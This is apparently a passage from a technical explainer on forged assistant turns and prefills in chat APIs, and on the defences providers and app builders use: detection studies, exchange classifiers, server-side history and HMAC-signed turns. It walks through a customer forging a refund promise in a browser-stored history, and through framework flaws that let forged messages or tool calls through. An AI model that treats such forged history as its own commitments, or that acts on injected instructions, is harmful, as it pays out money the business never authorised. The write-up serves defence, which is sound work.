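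All five models are open and have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude, GPT or Gemini. Their providers could use the method, since they have the weights it requires. But Llama3-8B's results differed from those of the other models, so a provider would have to test the method on its own model instead of assuming an average gain. The prefill test didn't include complete invented turns, so it doesn't show whether the training helps against them, which matters more to a provider that already rejects prefills.

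### Whether models notice inserted text

A model might also protect itself by recognising that it didn't write a message. Wang and colleagues, four of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, call this ability prefill awareness. They use the term for complete invented turns as well as partial ones.

In their experiment with harmless either-or questions, the researchers also asked each model afterwards whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" with its reasoning turned off. The results are conservative because the model had no chance to think the question over.

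Of 22 models that accepted such insertions, the researchers kept the eight with enough stable preferences to test. Only four of the eight detected inserted text better than chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, the results were as follows when the inserted text argued against its usual choice:

| Inserted text | Model flagged it | Flagged it but still followed it | Didn't flag it but departed from it |
|---|---|---|---|
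| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| First 25 words or so of the answer | 28% to 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The last row matters most for current Claude models because outside callers can still send them complete earlier answers. In that row, Opus 4.5 flagged fewer than one in ten. The first row is less realistic because Opus 4.5 doesn't let callers prefill its actual reasoning, so the researchers wrote a block of imitation reasoning at the start of the visible answer.

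Opus 4.5 never flagged text that nobody had tampered with. The researchers measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted text a model flags and the share of its own text it accepts. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on the reasoning test, where guessing gives 50%. The score looks modest because the model missed most insertions.

Stronger prompting improved detection considerably. With the most effective prompt, Opus 4.5 recognised 95% of the tampered reasoning. But warning models in advance that somebody might have inserted text also made them suspect more of their own writing. A provider that added such a warning to every conversation would get more false alarms as well as more detections.

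Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across all models and types of insertion, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. Style had a large effect on detection. When the researchers had a different model reword the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but were hardly any more likely to depart from it. Models had more trouble detecting text that imitated their own answers.

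Some apparent detection came from accidental formatting differences. In one set of work records, the testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them changed how often it denied writing the messages. Detection also varied with the type of conversation. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own turns from others' well in programming records but barely better than chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. The absence of false alarms on short preference questions did not extend to programming, where Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work.

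Models rarely mention inserted turns unless asked. Wang and colleagues describe an exception, which they selected as a clear example. An inserted turn had the assistant boast about committing fraud, and the user asked it to continue. Opus 4.5 refused and said that the earlier responses "are not things I would actually say". It judged the text against its own character, but this was an easy case because the content was so far from its usual behaviour.

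Even if a model could perfectly detect invented assistant messages, a provider couldn't use detection alone to decide which requests to block, because rejecting every invented message would also block developers' sample exchanges and imported conversations.

A model that detects an insertion may also infer that it is being tested and that its actions have no consequences. Under a root-level rule in OpenAI's new edition, thezvi reports, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This would help if an invented history looks artificial but the model has access to a real payment system.

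### Filters that read the whole exchange

A classifier checks what the text contains, so it does not need to determine who wrote it. It is usually a separate model that returns a score, such as the probability that the text helps somebody make a weapon. If the score exceeds a threshold, the server stops the request. What the classifier can catch depends on which parts of the conversation it reads.

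A filter needs the least compute when it reads only the newest user message. This is sensible in a normal chat, where everything earlier has either passed the filter already or come from the model. With a stateless API, however, the caller can supply the earlier turns too, and nobody may have checked them. The objectionable material can be in an assistant message while the newest user message contains only "continue". The framework Agno adds that word automatically to keep ordinary requests from failing, so a provider can't treat it as suspicious.

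A filter on the model's output catches some of these cases, but an answer can be just as hard to interpret by itself. In Anthropic's multiple-choice example of a prefill, the model's whole output is the letter C. That letter could stand for an ant or for the most dangerous item on a list, and the filter would receive the same character. A prefill makes this worse because the caller writes the beginning of the answer, so the output starts mid-sentence.

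Anthropic uses the term exchange classifier for a filter that checks an answer together with the conversation that led to it. Its input would be the question, the supplied words "The answer is (" and the letter C. It can classify the combined text as harmful or harmless regardless of who wrote the supplied words. The provider does have to include invented assistant turns in the training data, because a classifier trained only on genuine conversations, in which the assistant rarely writes anything harmful, could learn to give little weight to the assistant's side.

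A filter that checks every message in each request needs more computation than one that checks only the newest message. In a conversation with ten questions, the requests contain 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 messages, so the first filter checks 100 messages in total and the second checks 10. In general, the first filter checks *n*² messages in a conversation with *n* questions, unless it can reuse earlier calculations.

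A provider can reduce the compute needed by using two classifiers in sequence. A small one checks every exchange and passes any doubtful ones to a larger one. Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the large one uses 20, and the small one passes on 5% of exchanges. The average is then 2 units per exchange, instead of the 20 needed if the large classifier checked them all. The drawback is that exchanges the small classifier wrongly clears never reach the large one.

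A server can run the classifier on the complete answer or while streaming the text. Waiting for the complete answer gives the classifier the most evidence but delays the response to the end user. With streaming, the classifier has to classify an unfinished answer, and some harmful text may reach the caller before the classifier stops it.

### Refusal categories and mistaken refusals

Because most requests are harmless, even a small error rate produces many mistaken refusals. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of those. If the classifier also wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless requests, it produces 950 correct refusals and 999 mistaken ones. At 1%, the mistaken refusals rise to 9,990, more than ten for every correct one.

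Anthropic attaches a category to refusals on its API, in a field called `stop_details.category`. Since 24 September 2026, it has again charged for refusals that arrive before any output if the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`. These names appear to refer to biological risks, help with building advanced language models, and attempts to obtain the model's hidden reasoning. The prefix check is also aimed at attempts to obtain hidden reasoning.

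Anthropic chose these three categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. It still doesn't charge for refusals before any output in its other categories, which suggests that mistakes are more common there. But if few customers ask about a subject, a classifier can produce a low volume of false positives and still stop a large share of the legitimate requests on that subject.

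Anthropic already billed for refusals partway through an answer in every category. When it bills for a refusal before any output, it charges the usual rates of the model that ran the request. On Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, a refused request with a 100,000-token history would cost 80 cents, before any discount for cached text. Anthropic did not change its credit for retrying a refused request.

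A classifier that reads the whole conversation can also keep refusing after the end user has changed the subject. The stateless program resends the same history with each request, so a turn that triggered the classifier once may trigger it again. The developer can delete the turn, but on models that enforce the prefix check, any reasoning blocks that came after that turn will no longer match the conversation.

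Classifiers are least useful when the invented text harms only one business. An offer of 20% off isn't dangerous, and thousands of shops legitimately send one every day. To recognise a false offer, a filter would need the shop's prices and a record of what its assistant really offered, which the developer has but the provider normally doesn't.

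## What application builders must check

The provider can't tell whether an assistant message in a shop's request is an example written by a programmer or a forgery by a customer, because both arrive under the shop's API key. The shop can tell them apart if its server keeps a copy of every genuine answer it passes to the customer.

### A refund promise added in the browser

Suppose a shop's support chat stores the conversation in the customer's browser. With each question, the browser sends the complete message list to the shop's server, which adds the system prompt and the API key and forwards everything to the provider.

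A customer wants to return $89 headphones after 60 days. The model correctly refuses, because the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. Before asking again, the customer adds two messages to the list in the browser:

| Message | Role | Content | Real author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | Asks to return the headphones | Customer |
| 2 | assistant | Refuses, citing the 30-day limit | Model |
| 3 | user | Asks for an exception | Customer, added later |
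| 4 | assistant | Promises a full refund of $89 | Customer, added later |
| 5 | user | Asks for the refund now | Customer |

The request doesn't contain the last column, and the provider cannot fill it in. The model treats message 4 as its own earlier promise and may pay the refund if it has a tool for doing so.

After the repair, the browser sends only this:

```
{
  "conversation_id": "c-4821",
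  "text": "Please send me the refund now."
}
```

The shop's server finds messages 1 and 2 in its own database, adds the new text with the role "user", and sends all three messages to the provider. The model now receives a refusal followed by a demand for a refund. The customer can still add extra fields to the request, but the server ignores them.

The developer can make the repair in these steps:

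1. Accept only new text from the browser. The server assigns the role "user" itself and never copies a role from the request.
2. Load the earlier turns from the application's own database, after checking that the conversation belongs to the signed-in customer. Save each answer there when it arrives from the provider.
3. If the browser has to send anything besides text, such as a photo of a damaged product, accept only the roles and content types on a short list and reject everything else.
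4. If the history has to stay in the browser, sign each turn together with its conversation and position, and check the signatures on every request.

Microsoft gives similar advice for AG-UI, a protocol that connects chat interfaces to AI agents. It calls the attack "message list injection", a term that covers forged assistant messages and tool calls. Microsoft recommends placing a trusted server between the end user and the agent. The server builds the message list and includes only messages with the user role. Microsoft also tells developers to generate conversation identifiers on the server from secure random values and to check who owns each one, because AG-UI has no authorisation of its own. Without an ownership check, a user who obtained another user's identifier could continue that person's conversation and ask the model what it contained.

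Only the shop's server should be able to write to the database. Microsoft warns that an attacker who compromises the store could change the roles of messages, and it treats restoring a saved session from an untrusted source like accepting untrusted input.

An application can follow these steps and still let customers edit earlier questions. The browser can send the question's position and the new wording, and the server can cut its own copy of the conversation at that point and continue from there. Because the server uses its own copy, the customer can't edit the model's answers.

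The customer can also write "You already promised me a refund" in an ordinary message. The claim then appears as the customer's words rather than the model's, but the model could still accept it or promise a refund by mistake. The refund tool should therefore look up the purchase date and reject requests made more than 30 days after purchase, whatever the conversation contains. Microsoft advises developers to treat the arguments a model passes to a tool as untrusted and to require human approval for high-risk actions. Its Agent Framework runs tools without approval by default.

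### Signing a history kept in the browser

Some applications can't keep conversations on their servers, for example because they have told users they won't. The server can instead attach a tag to each turn before sending it to the browser. It computes the tag from the text and a secret key using HMAC, a standard function. When the browser returns the history, the server recomputes the tags and compares them with the returned ones. A customer without the key can't make a valid tag for a promise the assistant never made.

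The simplest version covers only the text of each answer:

```
tag = HMAC(key, text)
```

A valid tag shows that the server once issued the text, but not in which conversation. Suppose the customer had asked in another chat about a faulty kettle, and the model had answered, "Yes, we'll refund you in full." The customer could copy that answer and its tag into the headphones conversation. The customer could also swap two answers within one conversation, so that a "yes" to one question appeared to answer another.

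To prevent both, the server can sign every turn, including the customer's, together with the conversation's identifier *c*, the turn's position *i* and its role:

```
tag[i] = HMAC(key, c, i, role[i], text[i])
```

One kind of transplant still works. The customer sends the same history twice with different questions at position 3. In one request, the customer asks whether the shop sells gift cards, and the model answers "Yes, of course" at position 4. In the other, the customer asks for a refund on the headphones, and the model refuses. The server has issued valid tags for both questions and both answers, so the customer can combine the refund question with "Yes, of course".

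Including the previous turn's tag closes this gap:

```
tag[i] = HMAC(key, c, i, role[i], text[i], tag[i-1])
```

Each tag now depends on everything before it, so "Yes, of course" is valid only after the question about gift cards. Anthropic's prefix check similarly ties a reasoning block to the conversation before it. The server should also include the customer's account in the signed data, or one customer could give a whole signed conversation to another.

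| What the customer does | Tag covers the text only | Tag also covers conversation, position and role | Tag also covers the previous tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a new promise | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Copies an answer from another conversation | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Swaps two answers | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Combines a question and an answer from two versions of the conversation | Missed | Missed | Detected |
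| Removes the latest turns | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row matters if the model promises a refund by mistake and corrects itself in its next answer. The customer can send back the conversation as it stood before the correction, and every tag will be valid because that history existed. To detect this, the server has to store the latest tag of each conversation, which takes a few dozen bytes. An application that can't store that can sign an expiry time with each turn, so that an old version works only for a limited period.

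### What chat frameworks accept

Many developers build their chat on a framework, and which of these checks they get depends on its defaults. Pydantic's *Overview* of the chat interfaces in its agent framework, Pydantic AI, says that AG-UI and a protocol from the web company Vercel are both "designed around the client transmitting the full conversation history on each request". An application that follows either design therefore starts with the unrepaired version of the shop's request.

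By default, Pydantic AI cleans up some of what the browser sends. It replaces system prompts with the developer's own and drops tool calls that have no result, so that the agent doesn't run a call the model never made. It also removes file addresses that could make the provider fetch private files with the server's credentials. These defaults don't remove assistant text, so a forged refund promise would still reach the model.

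For stricter protection, Pydantic recommends storing the history on the server and passing it to Pydantic AI through the `message_history` parameter. The framework doesn't clean this parameter's contents, so a developer who filled it with the browser's message list would lose even the default protection.

The clean-up has also failed at least once. OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how an outside caller could run a server tool with arguments of their choice, without the model's involvement. The flaw was rated 6.5 out of 10 for severity and didn't let callers run tools that required approval. Pydantic fixed it in versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0. An application that accepted only new user text would not have depended on the faulty code.

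Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, treats the whole message history as trusted. Its *Trusted Message History* warns that if the history ends with a tool call, the Python version runs the tool directly. Whoever wrote the call chooses the tool and its arguments, so an attacker who forges the history could trigger a refund without having to persuade the model. The document provides code that removes such calls, but notes that forged text and tool results elsewhere in the history still reach the model. It recommends building the history from the application's own records.

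Vercel's *Chatbot Message Persistence*, a guide for developers using its AI SDK, has examples of both designs. In one, the server passes the browser's message list to the model, then saves the list and the new answer as the stored conversation. If the list contained a forged promise, the server would save it in the shop's own database. If the shop later started loading its history from there, as in step 2, the promise would look like a genuine record.

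In another of Vercel's examples, the browser sends only its latest message and the server loads the rest of the conversation. This is close to the repaired request, but the browser still sends a complete message object, including the role, and the sample code doesn't check that the role is "user". Vercel says the guide leaves out authorisation and other real-world considerations, so a developer who copies the code has to add them.

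The sample code does run a function that checks messages before they reach the model. According to Vercel's *validateUIMessages*, the function compares them with schemas for metadata, data parts and tools. A schema describes a message's form, such as which fields a tool call must contain. A message that promises $89 therefore passes if its form is correct, regardless of who wrote it.

Message identifiers also need checking, because the browser generates them for user messages by default. If an application stores messages under these identifiers, a new message that reuses an old identifier could overwrite an earlier answer. The server can avoid this by assigning its own identifiers.

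Framework makers have paid more attention to forged system messages than to forged assistant messages. The security company Aikido (2026) reported that Vercel's AI SDK, up to version 6.0.169, silently accepted system messages in the list supplied by the caller. An application that forwarded the browser's list therefore let end users override the developer's instructions. Vercel added a setting, `allowSystemInMessages`, and the SDK rejects system messages when the developer leaves it unset, according to the release notes in *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.188*. The setting applies only to the system role, so it doesn't stop forged assistant messages.

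Some instructions still lead developers to trust the message history that a browser sends. TanStack, which makes open-source web libraries, tells developers upgrading its AI library to pass the browser's message list to the model "as it is", and says this suits most servers. It is suitable if a false history could harm only the person who wrote it, as in a private writing assistant. A shop whose assistant can issue refunds needs further checks, because a customer could use a false history to get a refund they aren't owed.

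Cloudflare's *Chat agents* describes a framework that saves conversations in a database on the server and builds each model request from them. This protects the application only if the browser can't add assistant messages to the database. A developer can test this by sending an assistant message from a test account and checking what the server stored.

### What gateways can check

Some companies route their requests through a gateway, which may limit spending or filter content. The gateway normally receives the message list after the application has built it, so it has no more information than the provider about who wrote each message.

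A gateway can still screen the text of messages. In *Module 7*, a training exercise from the networking company F5 for its AI Gateway, the developer adds a prompt-injection filter after a user has persuaded an assistant to reveal its system prompt. By default, the filter uses a threshold of 0.5 and skips system messages, but the developer can change both settings. A filter like this may recognise an attempt to extract instructions but may miss a polite promise of a refund, because it looks like normal customer service.

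A company could instead have the gateway store the conversations and accept only new user text from the application. This would fix the problem in one place for all of the company's chat applications. The gateway would then need the same ownership checks and protected database as the shop's server.

Gateways also rewrite requests and replies, sometimes by accident. Anthropic says the common failure in gateways for Claude Code, its programming tool, is a mismatch between the client's format and the upstream provider's. For example, when Claude Code uses Amazon Bedrock's format, it expects a binary stream and can't read the reply if the gateway converts the stream to another type.

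Changes to earlier messages can be harder to trace when a gateway makes them. For example, a gateway might replace phone numbers with asterisks before forwarding a conversation to Claude. If it makes the same replacement every time, Anthropic's prefix check passes because the provider always receives the same text. But if its operator adds a rule for postal addresses halfway through the conversation, any earlier message that contains an address changes, and the reasoning blocks after it fail the check. The developer would see an error about an edited history even though the application's own copy hadn't changed.

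### Identifying the customer behind a request

If a provider detects misuse but can't tell which end user is responsible, it can only act against the developer's whole account. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that developers assign identifiers to their users. Developers can choose whether to send these to Anthropic, which would let it locate violations more precisely. If they do, they should hash the identifiers to protect users' privacy.

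Anthropic launched user profiles on 20 October 2026. To use them, a platform registers each customer, receives an identifier and sends it in the `anthropic-user-profile-id` header of every request for that customer, according to Anthropic's *User Profiles*. A profile can represent an individual who uses the platform's product or a company to which the platform resells access.

The platform can supply details such as the customer's name, country and sign-up date. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, Anthropic doesn't verify the customer's account details. It separately records which approvals it has granted the customer, such as one labelled "cyber". The platform can also send customers a link to a verification portal.

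A day after the launch, Anthropic added fields that show whether it has restricted or banned the customer behind a profile. Platforms can also request access to a beta service that notifies them when a restriction begins or ends, so they don't have to keep checking. If one customer of the headphones shop asked its chat for help with a cyberattack, Anthropic could block that customer without blocking the others.

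The forged refund would probably go unnoticed, because nothing in the request looks like misuse. A profile also doesn't identify who wrote each message, so Anthropic could blame an innocent customer for harmful assistant messages in a developer's own sample exchanges.

Attribution also depends on the platform telling its customers apart. A banned customer who opens another account gets a clean profile unless the platform notices the connection. A dishonest reseller could spread its traffic over invented customers. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic's rules from 12 November 2026 prohibit misrepresenting end users when integrating its models into other services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company throttle, suspend or terminate the access of anyone it suspects of a violation, including the end users of other companies'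 products. Anthropic can use these powers once it suspects that a profile is false, but it first has to detect the false profile from details that it doesn't verify.

Anthropic advises developers to store an identifier with every API call so that they can find the content later. If the shop keeps that identifier and its own copy of the conversation, it can check for itself whether the model ever promised the $89 refund.

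## What developers lose and what replaces it

The restrictions on prefills and on edits to earlier turns also affect developers who never meant to mislead anyone. They used prefills to set the format or tone of an answer, and they edited old turns to save money or correct mistakes. Anthropic suggests a replacement for most of these uses. But a prefill guaranteed how an answer began, while many of the replacements are instructions that the model may not follow.

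### Getting valid JSON

Prefilling an opening brace got Claude to start its answer as JSON, but the model could still leave out a field or add a comment after the closing brace.

Structured outputs control the whole format of an answer. The developer sends a schema with the request, and the server makes the answer fit it. In an example from Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude extracts details from an email in which John Smith asks about the Enterprise plan and requests a demo. The schema requires three text fields (his name, email address and plan) and a true-or-false field called `demo_requested`.

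The server enforces the schema through constrained decoding. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual. The server rules out the tokens that would break the schema and scales up the rest:

P′(t) = P(t) / S if the schema allows token t, and 0 otherwise

S is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has written `"demo_requested":` and gives "true" a probability of 60%, "false" 20% and "Tuesday" 20% (made-up figures). The schema rules out "Tuesday", so S is 80%. Dividing by S gives 75% for "true" and 25% for "false".

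The field will now hold a valid value, but that value has a one in four chance of being wrong. Text fields are even less protected, because any string fits. If the email had contained no address, the model would still have had to fill the required `email` field and might have invented one. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing an empty value, but their programs still have to check the content. An answer that hits its length limit can also stop before the closing brace.

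For classification, a structured output schema can limit a field to a list of labels. This replaces the prefill "The answer is (" in the question about the ant, but uses a few more output tokens than a single letter. OpenRouter tells its customers that structured outputs, unlike a prefill, constrain the answer "without skipping thinking".

Some customers can't use structured outputs. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic offers them for only five models, none newer than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use them on the Fable models. These customers have to ask for the format in the prompt and retry when the answer doesn't parse. The feature also produces only JSON, while a prefill could start a YAML file or any other format.

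Structured outputs were still new when Anthropic stopped accepting prefills. The public beta began on 14 November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, less than three months before Opus 4.6 came out.

### Forcing a tool call

Developers could also get JSON by declaring a tool and forcing the model to call it, since a tool call's input is JSON. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives an example in which the request forced the model to call a tool named `record_summary` and asked it to summarize "The meeting moved to Thursday." The model had to put its summary in the tool's input, where the developer's program could read it.

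Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return a 400 error for requests that force a call to a specific tool. They also reject requests that require a tool call without naming the tool. Developers can still forbid tool calls or let the model decide whether to call a tool.

Anthropic recommends letting the model decide whether to call the tool and adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Call the record_summary tool with your result." The developer can also mark the tool as `strict`, which applies constrained decoding to its input. This guarantees the form of any call but doesn't guarantee that the model will make one. OpenRouter describes Fable 5.1 as reliable at following explicit tool instructions, but a program must still handle plain-text answers.

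Sometimes the developer needs the model to call a tool, not just return JSON. In another of Anthropic's examples, a customer of an electronics shop asks whether they can still return headphones they have opened. The shop wants its assistant to search the help centre before it answers. Anthropic suggests adding a system message that requires the search on that turn. A developer who needs certainty can run the search in ordinary code and give the model the result.

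### Introductions, interrupted answers and characters

Developers used prefills such as "Here is the requested summary:" to stop the model from writing its own introduction. Anthropic now advises them to tell Claude in the system prompt to respond directly, and to list phrases to avoid. It adds that a program can remove the occasional introduction that still appears. That is easy if the developer asks for the answer inside a pair of tags and keeps only the text between them. Without tags, the program has to guess where the introduction ends.

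Resuming an interrupted answer is harder without prefill. If a report stopped mid-sentence, a developer could previously send the partial text back as a prefill, and the model would continue from the last token. Anthropic's replacement is for the developer to quote the end of the interrupted text in a user message and ask Claude to continue from there. Claude then starts a new turn, so it may repeat the last few words, begin the sentence again or comment on the interruption. The program therefore has to check where the two pieces meet before joining them.

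Anthropic suggests repeating the request if the end user won't notice the delay. This avoids having to join two pieces of text but costs more. Suppose Fable 5.2 stops after 6,000 tokens of an 8,000-token report. At $40 per million output tokens, writing the whole report again costs 32 cents. Writing only the last 2,000 tokens costs 8 cents, plus about 5 cents for the model to read the first 6,000 as input. These figures exclude the original prompt and any reasoning.

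Prefills also helped a model stay in character. In an example from an older Anthropic guide, Claude had played Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns when the user sent a picture of a muddy shoe. Without a prefill, Claude dropped the role and began "As an AI assistant, I would be happy to analyze the image". When the developer prefilled "[Sherlock Holmes]", Claude began "Ah, what have we here?" and addressed Watson.

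The second version also described the character in the system prompt (role prompting), so the comparison doesn't show how much the prefill contributed. Developers can still use role prompting, and Anthropic suggests moving reminders that used to be prefills into the user's turn. A reminder makes the model more likely to start with the right words, whereas a prefill put those words directly into the response.

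### Examples, shorter histories and other models

Developers can still write sample exchanges as past turns. Anthropic also recommends putting examples in the prompt between `<example>` tags, so that Claude can distinguish them from instructions. Tagged examples also don't look like Claude's earlier replies in the conversation.

The prefix check causes problems for programs that choose new examples for each question, such as the three most similar cases in a database. If the examples come at the beginning of the conversation, replacing them changes the text before every later reasoning block. The program can avoid this by putting each set of examples next to its question and leaving it there.

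Trimming a long history causes the same problem. A developer might want to delete the contents of files a coding agent read an hour ago, but the agent's later reasoning depends on an unchanged history. Since 14 September 2026, a beta feature has let developers request a summary from Anthropic's server when they choose. The request can run in the background, and the developer can keep recent turns word for word after the summary. According to Anthropic, the reasoning in those turns can stay valid, which isn't possible when the developer's own program writes the summary.

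A summary is no substitute for deleting a single item. If a customer types a card number by mistake, a careful developer will want to delete it from the history at once. On models that enforce the prefix check, a developer who does so has to give up the reasoning that came after the number.

Developers also lose reasoning when a conversation switches models in some directions, such as from Fable 5.1 to an older model. This can happen because a router picks a cheaper model, or because a classifier refused the request and the program retries it on another model. Anthropic doesn't bill for the reasoning that the server drops, but it warns that the new model has to plan again, which can make its first turn slower and more expensive.

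### Adding an instruction instead of editing one

Many programs change the system prompt during a conversation, for example to add the current date or a rule the team has just agreed on. On Anthropic's newer models, they can instead add a system message among the ordinary messages, at the point where the instruction begins to apply. In an example from Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude is reviewing code when the developer adds "From now on, every suggestion must include explicit type annotations."

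A system message like this takes priority over the end user's requests, just as the original system prompt does. If two system messages conflict, the later one wins. The message must follow a user message or the result of a tool that Anthropic runs, and must either end the request or come directly before an assistant message.

The history becomes append-only, meaning the program adds to the end and changes nothing before it. This keeps reasoning blocks valid and makes prompt caching more effective. The server processes the tools first, then the system prompt, then the messages, and it can reuse earlier calculations only up to the first byte that differs from a recent request. Changing one word of the system prompt therefore forces it to process the whole conversation again.

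Input tokens for Fable 5.1 normally cost $10 per million. Reading from the cache costs 0.025 times as much, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, and writing to the five-minute cache costs 1.25 times as much. Reading a 200,000-token conversation entirely from the cache therefore costs 5 cents. Writing the whole conversation to the cache again after a change to the system prompt costs about $2.50, or fifty times as much.

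A mistake at LiteLLM showed the effect on real bills. In late May 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began sending system messages mid-conversation. Some older models on Amazon Bedrock rejected them, so LiteLLM released an update on 4 July that moved these messages into the main system prompt. This ended the errors but changed the beginning of the conversation about every three turns.

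For the customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM's developers wrote that every request still returned a correct answer, so only the cache figures and the bill showed that anything was wrong. They released a fix on 10 July.

An append-only history also accumulates old instructions. For reminders that matter for only one turn, Anthropic offers a beta setting that hides a system message from the model once a later user message arrives. The program has to keep resending the hidden message word for word, but Anthropic doesn't charge for it. A role-play application could use this to remind Claude of its character on every turn without old reminders accumulating in the model's context.

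Anthropic doesn't support mid-conversation system messages on models before Opus 4.8, so developers using Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 have neither these messages nor prefills. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed directly after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions that arrive through tools. If an end user types something while one of these models is working, Anthropic recommends adding the text to the user message that contains the tool result.

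### Agents that stopped working

Some programs broke after February 2026 even though their developers had never deliberately used a prefill. An agent's history can end with an assistant message for other reasons. For example, a program may store one agent's draft as an assistant message, then send the same history to a second agent for review. Older Claude models accepted this request and continued the draft, but newer ones reject it.

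Agno released its fix, the automatic "continue" message, on 2 April, eight weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes the result before the fix as "silent failures or malformed requests". The fix works the same way whichever company serves the model.

Users of Google's coding tool Antigravity had more trouble. In the forum thread *Bug*, one reported losing 130 prepaid credits and another 500 on tasks that failed before producing anything useful. One wrote that the problem had lasted at least three months. Another found that sending "continue" after a long answer helped, the same repair done by hand. No one from Google confirmed the suspected cause in the thread.

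Adding a user message such as "continue" may cause the model to add material nobody asked for if its last answer was already complete. The framework also has to store the added message. Otherwise, the next request will lack it, and any reasoning the model produced after it will fail the prefix check.

### A wrapper that turns a prefill into an instruction

Developers who had used prefills on purpose needed a different fix. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no deprecation period, and published a wrapper around Anthropic's Python library that developers can adopt by changing one line of code. When a request ends with an assistant message, the wrapper removes that message and adds an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to begin its response with exactly that text.

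The output may often be the same as before, as ProAndMax says it is, but the model now has to produce the opening itself, so it can change the wording or refuse. The wrapper also edits the system prompt, so if the prefill changes between requests, the server can't reuse its cached work on the conversation, and later reasoning blocks fail the prefix check on models that enforce it.

Converting assistant text to a system message also gives it more authority. OpenAI gives assistant messages no authority, while Claude treats the system prompt as developer instructions. Anthropic warns developers not to put web pages, tool output or other outside text directly in a system message, because Claude would follow it as an instruction. A wrapper that moves assistant text there without checking who wrote it creates the same risk.

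The risk is small if the text is an opening brace in the developer's own code. But if the headphones shop still accepts the message list from the customer's browser, a customer could end the list with the beginning of a refund promise, and the wrapper would turn those words into an instruction from the shop. Claude could refuse to write the promise, which it couldn't do with a prefill, but it would treat any other instructions in the text as the shop's too.

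A safer wrapper would convert only text from the developer's own code and quote anything else in a user message. Developers can also replace the prefills directly. Anthropic says Claude Code includes a command that updates a program for a newer model, replaces its prefills and lists what the developer should check by hand.

### Researchers who test models with prefills

Safety researchers such as Qi and colleagues use prefills to find out how a model behaves once it has begun an unwanted answer. Asking the model to begin that way can't replace a prefill, because a model that declines never reaches the point they want to study.

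Researchers can apply to Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program to keep using certain retired models, most recently Opus 4.1. These models date from when Anthropic accepted prefills. Anthropic's release notes mention the program only in connection with retired models, so they don't show whether it can also give researchers prefill on current ones.

Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests of how its newest models continue partial answers. For example, researchers with ordinary API access couldn't measure Sonnet 5's reported regressions themselves. They can still insert complete assistant turns, as Wang and colleagues did, or run open models on their own machines, but neither method shows how a current Claude model continues an answer someone else started.

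Losing prefills makes it harder to find out whether a newer model's refusals have become deeper or still depend on the first few tokens, with the server's check hiding this. The loss matters less for judging what an ordinary customer can do, since customers can't send prefills to these models either.

### Replacements and remaining gaps

| Use | Replacement on newer Claude models | Remaining gap |
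|---|---|---|
| Forcing JSON | Structured outputs | Values can be wrong, and some customers can't use the feature |
| Forcing a tool call | An instruction to call the tool, with `strict` for its input | The model may not make the call |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt | An introduction sometimes gets through |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end, or a new attempt | The pieces may not join cleanly, and a new attempt costs more |
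| Staying in character | A role in the system prompt, with reminders | The developer can't fix the first words |
| Sample exchanges | Still allowed before the final user message | Changing them later invalidates reasoning |
| Shortening a history | A summary from Anthropic's server or the developer's program | Deleting a single item costs the reasoning after it |
| Changing instructions partway | Mid-conversation system messages | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 don't support them |
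| Switching models | Text and tool calls carry over | Some models can't use the earlier reasoning |
| Testing how a model continues a partial answer | Older Claude models and open models | Outsiders can't run the test on newer Claude models through the ordinary API |
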